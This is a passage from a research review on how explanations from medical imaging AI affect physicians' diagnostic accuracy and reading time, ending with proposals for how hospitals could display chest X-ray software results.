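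These results make it possible to calculate when explanations help on average. If g is the gain from an explanation when the AI is right, l is the loss when it is wrong, and p is the share of cases in which it is right, the average effect is:

p × g − (1 − p) × l

The effect is zero when p equals l / (g + l). Using the figures in Khanna and colleagues' abstract, this break-even point is 4.6 / (4.3 + 4.6), or about 52%. The figures in their main table give 44%.

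The next table applies the formula to the other experiments. The gains and losses are differences in accuracy between the explanation and the alternative. For Senoner and colleagues, they are changes in how often radiologists followed right advice and overruled wrong advice, which equal differences in accuracy on a yes-or-no question.

| Experiment | Comparison | Gain when right | Loss when wrong | Break-even | AI was right |
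|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues (abstract) | Reasons or none | 4.3 | 4.6 | 52% | 73% |
| Xu and colleagues, untrained people | Written explanation or prediction only | 4.8 | 6.5 | 58% | 83% |
| Senoner and colleagues | Heat map or score only | 9.7 | 6.9 | 42% | 90% |
| Johns Hopkins | Boxes or example films | 7.5 | 2.5 | 25% | 75% |

In every experiment, the AI was right often enough for the explanation to raise average accuracy. The break-even points are rough estimates, especially the last two, because the losses were measured on few films where the AI's advice was wrong.

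Explanations do harm only in the cases the AI gets wrong, and average accuracy gives the errors they cause the same weight as the errors they prevent. If the AI is right 73.4% of the time, the figures in the abstract by Khanna and colleagues imply a gain of about 3.2 points per case from right advice and a loss of about 1.2 from wrong advice. Explanations would therefore do more harm than good if the errors they caused were more than about 2.6 times as serious as those they prevented.

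The break-even point also depends heavily on whether the reader's first diagnosis was right. For students whose first diagnosis was right, it is 14.4 / (0.6 + 14.4), or 96%, and for those whose first diagnosis was wrong, it is about 9%. An AI is probably right more often in cases that students also get right, since some cases are easy for everyone, but 96% accuracy is still hard to reach. Showing reasons will therefore probably lower accuracy among physicians who already have the right answer and very likely raise it among those who don't, but neither the physician nor the software can identify in advance which group she is in.

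For chest X-rays, p depends on when the software shows its explanations. If it explains only its flags, p is the share of flags that are right, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 films with a 2% rate of pneumothorax, the software was right about 94.9% of the films but only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%. That is well below Khanna and colleagues' break-even of 52%. If their abstract's figures held for those flags, explanations would lead to about 0.8 more right decisions on the 18 true flags and about 2.3 more wrong decisions on the 49 false ones. The explanations would be worthwhile only if missing a pneumothorax were at least about three times as bad as acting on a false flag.

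It may well be that bad for a large pneumothorax, but not for an old rib fracture. The comparison is also only illustrative, because the students were reading text and trusted an AI that was usually right. A physician who knows that most flags are false should be harder to persuade.

### Brain scans and the cost of ignoring good advice

Under-reliance may be the bigger problem overall. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries. Each read 50 head CT scans for bleeding three times in separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction plus marks on the scan.

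*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports a trial in which 50 of the readers were radiologists and the AI was right about 80% of the scans. Rejecting correct advice hurt readers' performance more than accepting wrong advice did, and readers tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain. Marks reduced this under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

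Yesil also reports that correct AI advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who is right on about 80% of scans alone would then be right on about 88%. But this compares marked advice with no AI, so it combines the effect of the marks with the effect of the advice. It also leaves out the scans where the AI was wrong. Readers took about as long with the marks as without AI.

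Some of the imbalance between the two errors arises because the AI is right more often than it is wrong. If it is right about 40 scans and wrong about 10, a reader has four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept incorrect advice. A reader who rejects 10% of the correct advice and accepts 40% of the incorrect advice makes four errors of each kind. As AI gets more accurate, under-reliance will account for a growing share of errors even if physicians become no more sceptical.

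*Calibrating Reliance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations with more than 300 medical professionals. They read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and other tests, giving their own answer before they saw the AI's. The advice raised their accuracy by only two points on average. They ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, and ignoring good advice hurt their performance more.

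Explanatory marks that only made readers more willing to accept advice would still be useful if readers were too sceptical to begin with, as they apparently were on the brain scans.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ most clearly in how much wrong advice they included. None of the advice was wrong in the 2023 chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, about 10% was wrong in the one by Senoner and colleagues, and around a quarter was wrong in the studies by Khanna and colleagues and at Johns Hopkins. A study's average result depends heavily on this share. In the skin study, giving untrained people a written explanation instead of a bare prediction would raise their accuracy by 4.8 points if the AI were always right and by 2.9 points at the AI's actual accuracy of 83%, but would lower their accuracy by 0.9 points if the AI were right half the time.

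Experts can check advice against what they know, but they also start with more right answers that bad advice can change. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, adding reasons to wrong advice lowered accuracy by another 10.0 points among the quarter of students whose first answers were most accurate, and by another 2.6 among the least accurate quarter. However, all the participants were students, and the best of them may have known enough to answer correctly without having the experience to resist a persuasive argument. Xu said in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

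When the AI's advice was right in the Johns Hopkins experiment, internal and emergency physicians did better with boxes than with example films only if the AI reported high confidence. Radiologists did better with boxes only if it reported low confidence. Perhaps radiologists had the expertise to use a low-confidence box as a hint and check the area themselves, while the others needed a high-confidence result, but this is a guess. A result this specific needs to be repeated before a hospital relies on it.

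The effect of an explanation also depends on its type and on what it adds to a particular image. Heat maps made a large difference for the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study but hardly any for the untrained people judging moles. A lung lesion can be a small shadow anywhere on a large film, so it helps to know where the AI suspects one. A mole is usually obvious in its photograph, so a heat map adds little. The format of a written explanation matters too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment in which step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists more than a list of possible diagnoses.

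Several studies measured trust rather than accuracy, which makes explanations look better than they are, because greater trust improves accuracy only when the advice is correct. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found ten studies of clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five, made no clear difference in three, and could increase or decrease it in the other two. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* also reports gains in trust and confidence.

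### Catching errors or persuading

Supporters of explanations argue that physicians who see the AI's reasons can check them, and so will follow good advice and reject bad advice. Sceptics reply that explanations mainly persuade physicians, because a fluent argument makes any conclusion more believable.

The best evidence for the first view comes from the factory version of Senoner and colleagues' experiment, in which 48 workers at a Siemens plant in Switzerland looked for defects in photographs of circuit boards. Workers with heat maps followed 98.6% of the AI's right answers and overruled 96.9% of its wrong ones, compared with 93.5% and 86.4% for workers without them.

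Senoner and colleagues draw the same conclusion about experts in general, but their radiologists overruled fewer wrong answers with heat maps than without. A simple way to compare the groups is to subtract how often people accept wrong advice from how often they accept right advice. A larger difference means they are better able to distinguish right advice from wrong. The same calculation works for the untrained people in the skin study, because whether something is melanoma is also a yes-or-no question.

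| Readers and explanation | Change in accepting right advice | Change in accepting wrong advice | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, heat map | +5.1 | −10.5 | +15.6 |
| Radiologists, heat map | +9.7 | +6.9 | +2.8 |
| Untrained people, written explanation | +4.8 | +6.5 | −1.7 |

The heat maps made the factory workers much better at telling right advice from wrong. They made the radiologists more willing to accept both right and wrong advice, but little better at telling the two apart. The written explanations made untrained people slightly worse at distinguishing right advice from wrong.

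The likely reason is that some groups could check the explanation more easily than others. A worker can look at a highlighted spot on a circuit board and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist who looks at a highlighted shadow may still not know whether it is a lesion or two overlapping blood vessels. Someone without training who reads that a mole has an irregular border has no good idea how irregular is too irregular.

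Further evidence suggests that people often don't check. When the AI was right about a mole, untrained people gained more from written explanations than from heat maps or similar images, and the advantage was clearest among explanations dermatologists had rated poor. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a study of 41 physicians and pharmacists handling chemotherapy prescriptions. The participants accepted more of the AI's recommendations when they came with explanations, but got no better at spotting the wrong ones. In an earlier study by the same team, some participants skipped the explanations and others used them to confirm what they already believed.

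In the skin study, physicians who read written explanations were better at knowing when they were right, which supports the more hopeful view. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 when they worked without AI. Xu and colleagues think physicians were wary of the text and therefore thought harder. A physician who knows she is unsure can order a CT scan or call a radiologist, but an experiment that scores only the final diagnosis doesn't measure that benefit.

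For chest X-rays, the evidence so far favours sceptics of explanations, though much of it rests on only a few wrong AI answers per reader. Explanations probably help physicians catch errors more for some findings than for others. A box at the edge of a supposed pneumothorax shows a physician where to look for a thin line with no lung markings beyond it, and she may be able to see that the line is a skin fold. A sentence about a hazy patch that could be pneumonia gives her much less to check, and she is more likely to accept the AI's answer.

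## How much explanation physicians will read

Physicians say they want explanations, and in one experiment nearly 200 words of reasoning improved radiologists' diagnoses. Nobody seems to have measured whether physicians would read that much on an ordinary working day. They seem to welcome long text when it saves them some writing, though they may look at it for only a few seconds.

### Four meanings of "tolerate"

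A physician who tolerates an explanation may like it, open it, read it or use it well. She likes it if she rates it as helpful or says she wants it. Opening it applies only when the explanation is hidden until she clicks. Researchers can measure her reading time with a clock or an eye tracker. She uses it well if she accepts more of the AI's correct answers without also accepting more of its wrong ones.

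Any of these can happen without the others. The intensive care physicians in the eye-tracking study rated explanations highly regardless of how much they had looked at them. The untrained people who judged moles took in the written explanations well enough to be misled by them.

Alert researchers have mostly measured overrides and how long a message stays open. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025), which covers 82 studies with users, notes that most papers in its field measure understanding, trust and performance. Findings from the two fields can therefore seem to conflict when they don't. For example, a physician might close an alert in three seconds and rate an explanation four out of five in a survey.

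### Liking a box and a report

Participants in one survey gave their highest ratings to a box on the X-ray combined with a short written report. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, showed 33 participants chest X-ray findings with eight kinds of explanation and with none. They call the participants physicians, but 15% were medical students, and only 12% worked in radiology. The table gives average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for six of the nine options.

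| What the AI showed | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Chatbot conversation | 3.67 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heat map | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |

Adding a short report to a box raised the box's rating for use in practice from 3.55 to 3.88, but adding a chatbot conversation lowered it to 2.64. One sample report is 42 words long, which takes about ten seconds to read, while the chatbot's answers were longer.

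The speed column records opinions, since Wagner and Schlippe did not time anyone. They also ran a small test in which each participant saw one right and one wrong AI diagnosis with each kind of explanation. Half the participants trusted the false diagnoses. Even with the box and report, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Because each format had only one wrong case, the difficulty of the film could explain much of the difference between formats, but the survey gives no reason to think that the best-liked explanation helped participants avoid the AI's errors.

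Some of the errors may have been visible in the text. One sample screen pairs a diagnosis of atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, with a report that describes a small pneumothorax and lungs that are "otherwise clear". A physician who read the 42-word report would have had good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

### Reasons that improved diagnoses

The best evidence that radiologists can benefit from long written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 American radiologists recruited online each assessed 20 cases and typed their diagnoses in their own words. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from a collection of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and included no chest X-rays.

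The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice, including its mistakes, in one of three formats. Twenty-four saw a short answer with little or no reasoning. Thirty saw a list of five possible diagnoses, from most to least likely, with a brief justification for each. The remaining 23 saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

| | Short answer | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
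|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| GPT-4 was right | 75% | 65% (80% counting the whole list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in points | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

The brackets in the accuracy row are confidence intervals. The last two rows show ranges because Spitzer and colleagues separated cases with a sound explanation from cases with a faulty one.

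Step-by-step reasoning beat the short answer by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. The list and the reasoning were about equally long, so length can't explain why only the reasoning helped. The list may have made radiologists feel that the right diagnosis had to be on it.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the AI's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, about as often as those who saw the short answer.

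Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and about 15 when it gave a short answer. After adjusting for whether the AI was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with the short answer (interval 1.1 to 2.5). But in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, and reasoning no longer had a significant effect. That comparison is a strict test because it leaves out the cases where reasoning made the AI itself more accurate.

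It isn't clear how many of the 189 words the radiologists read. At four words a second, one explanation takes about 47 seconds to read, and all 20 take about 16 minutes. The radiologists had no time limit and had to spend at least ten seconds on each case. Spitzer and colleagues did not publish decision times by format and used them only to adjust one analysis. That analysis also adjusted for the length of the advice and of the radiologists' answers, and it reduced the reasoning group's lead over the group without AI from 12.2 points to 4.6.

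Radiologists may have skimmed the explanations. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94.0% if it was faulty. If they had checked each step, they should have followed it less often when the reasoning was faulty. In the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, the step-by-step version also gives a specific cancer diagnosis in its first sentence, while the short answer ends with a vaguer one. A radiologist could have got most of the benefit from that first sentence.

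The radiologists rated the advice about equally helpful in all three formats, but only one format clearly improved their accuracy. A department that asked its radiologists which format they liked would probably not have found the best one.

Better rationales can also do harm. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment by Jiyoung Song's team in Seoul, in which ten readers judged 100 chest cases from X-rays and other scans. Higher-quality rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, a language model wrongly diagnosed a tumour in the chest wall and gave a persuasive rationale, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

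### Text that replaces work

Radiologists may accept a page of text from an AI if it saves them from writing one. Myronenko and colleagues, who developed NVIDIA's reasoning model for chest X-rays, ran a small study in which two radiologists with more than ten years' experience read ten films, eight of them abnormal. They read each film under three conditions, always in the same order. They first dictated a report without AI, then saw only a list of the abnormalities the model had found, and finally saw its full reasoning and a structured report that they could copy and edit.

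Abnormal films took about 5.5 minutes without AI and about 2.5 minutes with the reasoning and the draft. Normal films took about the same time either way, because reporting software already starts with a template for a normal film. The radiologists mostly disagreed that the list of labels saved time. Given a label such as "pneumothorax", they still had to find the abnormality and describe it.

The study can't show that the radiologists wanted the reasoning, because it came with the draft, and the draft alone may have saved the time. They had also seen each film twice before they timed the last reading, which must have made it faster. The study had only two readers and ten films, and the developers ran it, so the halved time justifies a proper trial but little more.

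The figures also suggest that the radiologists did not read everything. During training, Myronenko and colleagues penalised answers shorter than 400 tokens (the word fragments that language models write in), because the model otherwise stopped once its list of findings was right. They judged 600 to 700 tokens, or roughly 450 to 525 words, the most useful length. Reading that much would take about two minutes, leaving about half a minute to check an abnormal film and edit the report.

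Other studies also found that drafts saved time. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), NVIDIA's follow-up for CT scans, radiologists reported an average of 26.25 minutes per scan without AI and 13.13 minutes with a draft to edit. The researchers describe the radiologists' assessments as preliminary perceptions. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) used a better design for chest X-rays, because one junior radiologist edited an AI draft while another independently reported the same patient's images without it. Three or more of the expert judges preferred the AI-assisted report in 52.7% of cases, and the drafts saved time even on films with several findings.

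Draft reports appeal to radiologists because reporting takes up so much of their day. A co-founder of Rad AI, which sells reporting software, estimated the share at 75% to 80% in Imaging Technology News. Physicians may therefore tolerate longer text when it replaces some of this work than when they can only read it.

*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that allows a closer test because it tracked where readers looked. Six radiology residents and two medical students reported the same 35 bedside chest X-rays in three ways, at least two weeks apart. They wrote a report in their own words, filled in a form with eight graded findings, and corrected the same form after an AI had filled it in. The AI gave no reasons.

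| | Own words | Empty form | Form filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per film | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Time looking at the report | 11 s | 5 s | 4 s |
| Agreement with experts (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

A list of labels beside the film saved the NVIDIA radiologists almost no time, while a similar list inside the report saved these readers 12 seconds per film. Whether the output goes into the finished report seems to matter more than its length.

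The readers looked at the AI-completed form for about four seconds, within the 2 to 8 seconds that clinicians typically leave an alert open. They liked this way of working best and it made them more accurate, but their short viewing time suggests that a draft physicians like can still go largely unread. This is a small problem for eight grades, which take a few seconds to check, but a serious one for a page of prose that a radiologist signs.

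Some evidence counts against the distinction. The empty form, without AI, saved 51 of the 63 seconds, and the AI's entries added no statistically significant saving for the four more experienced readers. Savings also look smaller in routine practice than in demonstrations, since the live trial at Northwestern University measured a gain of 15.5%, much less than a halving. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment also benefited from text that they could only read.

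The distinction between drafts and reasoning is a reasonable guess with some support, but nobody seems to have tested it by randomly assigning radiologists to a draft, the reasoning, both or neither, and timing them. It also applies mainly to radiologists. An emergency physician deciding whether to admit a patient writes only a line or two about the film, so a draft report saves her little work and mostly gives her more to read.

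Physicians don't always read a whole report, even when a colleague wrote it about their own patient. In *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, a survey of neuroradiologists and the clinicians who receive their reports, 35 of 59 clinicians said they routinely read the entire report, and 23 said they mainly read the conclusion. These answers are self-reported, so the true share who read everything may be lower.

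### Reading between phone calls

Khoobi and colleagues tested their readers in a quiet room with blackout windows, but radiologists at work are often interrupted. According to *Optimizing Radiology Workflow*, one study of daytime shifts found an interruption about every 12 minutes, lasting about 2.5 minutes on average, which is roughly a fifth of working time. In *Attention Was All It Needed. Now It’s Taking Ours*, Su Hwan Kim (2026) cites another study that put the share at 18% and found that radiologists started nearly 40% of the interruptions themselves.

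Interruptions can be as bad at night. *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* cites an average of 72 phone calls in a 12-hour overnight shift, or one every ten minutes. At many teaching hospitals, a single resident answers them all. In the survey of neuroradiologists, 18 of 21 said calls disturbed them for at least half of their reporting time.

Interruptions delay readers by more than the time they last. In an experiment reported in *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, interrupted readers took longer over three-dimensional scans, and eye tracking showed that this was because they had forgotten which areas they had already searched. It would be worth testing whether a radiologist who turns from a film to read 189 words might lose her place in the same way, although a single film is easier to search again than a stack of CT images.

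Kim distinguishes a physician's ability to check an AI's output from the capacity to do so. A radiologist may know enough to spot an error but lack the time to look for it. Developers usually offer explanations to improve ability, but each sentence of an explanation adds another claim to check, which uses up capacity. Similarly, the time that drafts save on writing can be spent on verifying them.

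Curtis Langlotz's complaint that detection software slows radiologists down is also about the burden of checking. But Hall (2026), in *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time*, describes a study in which software for assessing lung nodules on chest CT cut the median reporting time by more than three minutes. That software may have taken over some of the work of measuring and describing nodules, which radiologists normally do themselves. When software only marks a chest X-ray, the radiologist usually still has to describe the finding, as with the NVIDIA labels. Langlotz is probably right about software that only adds marks, but less so about software that does part of the radiologist's work.

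### How the predictions from alerts have fared

The next table shows which kind of tolerance each recent experiment or survey measured. None of them measured how often physicians open an explanation.

| Study | Liking | Reading | Using well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and Schlippe | Ratings | Not measured | Diagnoses after right and wrong advice |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Ratings | Decision time, not published by format | Accuracy, and following right and wrong advice |
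| Myronenko and colleagues | Ratings | Total time per film | Radiologists' own opinion only |
| Khoobi and colleagues | Ratings and preferred way of working | Gaze on the report | Accuracy |
| Song's team | Not reported | Not reported | Accepting right and wrong advice |

The alert research suggested that physicians would give unrequested text only a few seconds. That fits the four seconds in Khoobi and colleagues' experiment, but it may not hold for Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists, who had no queue of patients and gained from 189 words. The more specific predictions from the comparison with alerts have done as follows:

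1. **Repeated text will lose readers fastest.** Nobody has tested this for X-ray explanations. Spitzer and colleagues saw each radiologist once, and they call for studies that follow physicians over a longer period. Readers were still new to the AI's text in all of these experiments, so their reading times are probably higher than a hospital would see after six months.

2. **Physicians will seldom open detail that they have to request.** This is also untested in routine use. The researchers generally put the explanation on the screen for the physician, and no hospital seems to have published how often its radiologists or emergency physicians click to see an AI's reasons. Software could record those clicks automatically, so the missing figure would be cheap to collect.

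3. **Detail will be wasted where the reader and the AI agree.** This holds for accuracy. Good reasons barely helped Khanna and colleagues' medical students when their first diagnosis was already right. It fails for confidence, because the two NVIDIA radiologists said that the AI made them surer even when it only confirmed their conclusion, and more so with the full reasoning. That is useful if they were right and dangerous if both they and the AI were wrong.

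4. **Unread explanations can raise trust.** Nobody has run the direct test, with an explanation that has no content. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists followed correct advice about as often when the reasoning behind it was faulty, which fits the prediction. The Seoul experiment points the other way, since the quality of the rationale changed what readers accepted, and it could hardly have done so if they had not read at least some of it.

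## Deciding what to show, when and to whom

A hospital that buys chest X-ray software has to choose a display before better experiments are done. The evidence so far favours showing a short result on every film and longer text only where the physician and the software disagree. This display takes little time to read, but it gives no warning when both make the same mistake, so the hospital also has to check some of the films on which they agree.

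### What appears, what waits and what interrupts

Each flagged film should show a box around the suspected finding and one line naming it and its location, such as "possible pneumothorax, top of right lung". A physician can read that in about two seconds and check it against the film. The box covers part of the image and draws attention away from the rest, so physicians need to be able to hide it with a keystroke.

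Shulha, Hovdebo and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, worked with physicians in Montreal to build software that estimated from a chest X-ray how likely a patient with COVID-19 was to need intensive care. Its heat map showed only the patches that together accounted for 90% of the score, and physicians could turn it off or compare X-rays from different days. The physicians liked these features, but the study didn't measure their judgment. Showing fewer patches also doesn't make a heat map a more accurate account of how the model reached its score.

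The AI's finding should appear automatically, since decision support that physicians had to seek out did badly in trials. Rationales, similar past cases and details about the model should appear only when the physician clicks for them, because long text mostly goes unread and can persuade people of a wrong answer. This means some physicians will miss an explanation that would have corrected their mistake.

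A pop-up suits only an urgent finding that the physician has not noticed, and even under that rule most pop-ups can be false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 films, 18 of the 67 pneumothorax flags were right. Suppose the physician finds 14 of those 18 herself and correctly reads the other 49 flagged films as clear. A pop-up for every disagreement would appear 53 times and be right four times, or one time in 13. The line "about one in four films with this flag shows a pneumothorax" would be true of all 67 flagged films but would greatly overstate the chance of a pneumothorax in the 53 she had read as clear.

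The hospital could reserve pop-ups for flags above a stricter cut-off and still show the rest as a box. If the cut-off had 70% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, and she missed the same share of the flagged cases, there would be about eight pop-ups per 1,000 films, three of them correct. The real result would probably be worse, because a strict cut-off tends to select obvious cases, which she is least likely to miss.

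Moving a film up the reading list adds no reading time. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes a study of head CTs in which software reordered the list without the radiologists knowing. The median time to a report fell from 512 to 19 minutes for non-urgent scans that the software flagged. In a second study, radiologists could see the flags. Reports on flagged outpatient scans took 70 minutes instead of 674, but there was no clear change for emergency scans, which may already have been near the front. Other patients move back in the queue, including any whose disease the software missed.

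### A time budget

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 chest films a day. A full rationale of about 160 words takes 40 seconds to read, and a one-line box takes 5 seconds.

| Display | Seconds | Time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Full rationale on every film | 100 × 40 | 67 minutes |
| Box and one line on every film | 100 × 5 | 8 minutes |
| Box and one line on every film, full rationale on ten disagreements | 100 × 5 + 10 × 40 | 15 minutes |

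Fifteen minutes is probably too low, because it covers reading the messages but not checking them. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* cites a study of software for detecting bleeding on head CTs, in which false flags lengthened the median reading by 74 seconds. If six of the ten disagreements were false flags and each added 74 seconds, the total would rise by more than 7 minutes.

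An emergency physician who reads ten films in a shift could read every rationale in under 7 minutes, so reading time matters less for her. The stronger reason to keep her text short is that written rationales tend to make people with little training more willing to accept wrong advice.

Reasons can also do the most good and the most harm when the software and the radiologist disagree. Some of the ten are films that the radiologist misread, and the rest are the software's errors. In Khanna and colleagues' study, good reasons helped students a lot when their first diagnosis was wrong, and bad reasons hurt them a lot when it was right. The text shown with these films should therefore help the physician check the finding, not argue for it. The card that Han and colleagues tested did this by telling readers where on the film to look and what to look for. Such a card could be much shorter than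 160 words.

### When both are wrong

If the physician and the software make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so no extra text appears. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* suggests this may be rare. In that study of head CTs, radiologists missed 12 bleeds and the software missed 45, but they never missed the same one.

The miss rates imply that there were about 1,100 bleeds. If the radiologists' and the software's errors were unrelated, we would expect only about 0.5 shared misses, so finding none doesn't show that the software is especially good at finding what radiologists overlook. Chest films are harder. If a radiologist and the software each miss 20% of small nodules, about 4% of the nodules will be missed by both if their errors are unrelated, and more if the same nodules are hard for both.

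In April 2026, the FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition to exempt some radiology software from review before sale. The company had argued that radiologists readily notice changes that affect safety. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency replied that people may not know whether the reader, the software and the true diagnosis agree until a misdiagnosis has occurred.

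So a hospital should have a colleague reread some of the films on which the first reader and the AI agreed, without seeing either answer. Showing the first reader the AI's full rationale would not expose shared errors, because it would only make them more convincing. Suppose both are wrong on three of the day's 90 agreed films and a colleague rereads five of the 90 at random. She will find a shared error about every six days, and the rereading will take perhaps 5 minutes a day. Over 250 working days she will find about 42 in 1,250 films, enough to estimate the true rate at roughly 2.3% to 4.3%.

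Rereading random films measures how often shared errors occur but leaves 17 of every 18 uncorrected. The hospital could catch more by choosing films where an error is likely, such as one read as normal from a patient with a high fever and low oxygen. It would still need to reread some random films, because a hand-picked sample can't give the overall error rate.

### Who reads first

The physician should normally record a reading before the software's result appears. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, physicians deferred to the AI more when its answer came first. The software also can't identify a disagreement until it has the physician's answer. Recording a reading with one click for "normal", "abnormal" or "unsure" might take 3 seconds, or 5 minutes over 100 films.

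Showing AI results too late can delay the correction of missed findings. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* describes a department where residents read head CTs without AI from midnight until 8.29 a.m., and a senior radiologist saw the AI's results when checking the reports in the morning. This kept the residents' readings independent, but a bleed that a resident missed at 1 a.m. could go unnoticed for hours. Releasing the result as soon as the resident files a reading would avoid most of that delay.

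Draft reports are harder to fit in, because a draft saves time only if it arrives before the radiologist has written a report. A department could ask for the one-click impression first and then show the draft. This would preserve most of the time saved, but it would protect the radiologist's independent judgment less than a written report would, because a click commits her to much less.

### Radiologists and non-specialists

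Radiologists and non-specialists need different displays. A radiologist usually knows what a pneumothorax looks like and needs to be shown only where it is. An emergency physician may also need to know what to look for there and how to reach a radiologist. Her display should recommend the next step, such as a CT scan, because she is treating the patient.

Two displays cost more to build and test than one. They can also cause confusion when an emergency physician phones the radiologist about a line the radiologist can't see, so each physician should be able to open the other's view. A simpler design would show everyone the same box and line, and open the card automatically for non-specialists who disagree with the software.

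### Showing doubt

A physician shown a score such as 0.87 has to work out what it means. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes an alternative to such scores that Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested on mammograms. Their software sorted its results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, in which radiologists should rely on their own assessment. Sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the three categories, though the article also gives the last figure as 93%. Specificity did not differ significantly.

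About a third of the mammograms that unaided readers called normal showed cancer, so cancer was far more common in the test than in ordinary screening. The result needs repeating in normal practice, but the idea suits chest X-rays, where the message might read "software unsure, use your own reading".

The limits of the zones are hard to choose. A wider uncertain zone removes the AI's help on more of the hardest films, but a narrower one labels more unreliable results as reliable. Each hospital has to set the limits using its own films, since Chapagai and colleagues found that cut-offs from one hospital can fail at another. "Use your own reading" is also poor advice for a junior doctor who has no firm reading, so her screen should tell her to ask a radiologist.

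### Rejecting a finding

Physicians should have to give a reason only when they reject an urgent finding. Evidence on whether required reasons improve care is mixed, but the hospital could use reasons such as "skin fold" or "already has a drain" to learn what triggers false flags. If physicians spent 5 seconds giving a reason for each of the 49 false pneumothorax flags per 1,000 films, the total would be about 4 minutes.

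The greater risk is that accepting a finding takes one click and rejecting it takes three, which pushes a tired physician towards accepting. Both should take the same effort, and physicians should have a third choice, "not sure, ask a radiologist". Rejecting a finding should never trigger a hard stop that blocks the physician's next step.

### Four films

Suppose an emergency physician reads four films at night and records her reading before she sees the software's result. A radiologist will read them in the morning.

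| Film | Her reading | Software's result | What appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear normal | Normal | Nothing found | A tick |
| Obvious pneumonia | Pneumonia, lower right | Pneumonia, lower right | Box and one line |
| Doubtful nodule | Unsure | Uncertain, upper left | Box, "software unsure", and a card on what to check |
| Missed pneumothorax | Normal | Pneumothorax, top right | Pop-up with box and one line, then the card |

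The tick shows the physician that the software has finished. Reading a paragraph on why the film is normal would take her 40 seconds and probably change nothing. A colleague may still reread the film as part of the random sample.

On the pneumonia film, she starts treatment and doesn't need the rationale. But the software has to compare the location of the finding as well as the diagnosis. If she saw a patch in the lower right lung and the software's box was in the upper left, both diagnoses would be pneumonia, but they would be based on different parts of the film.

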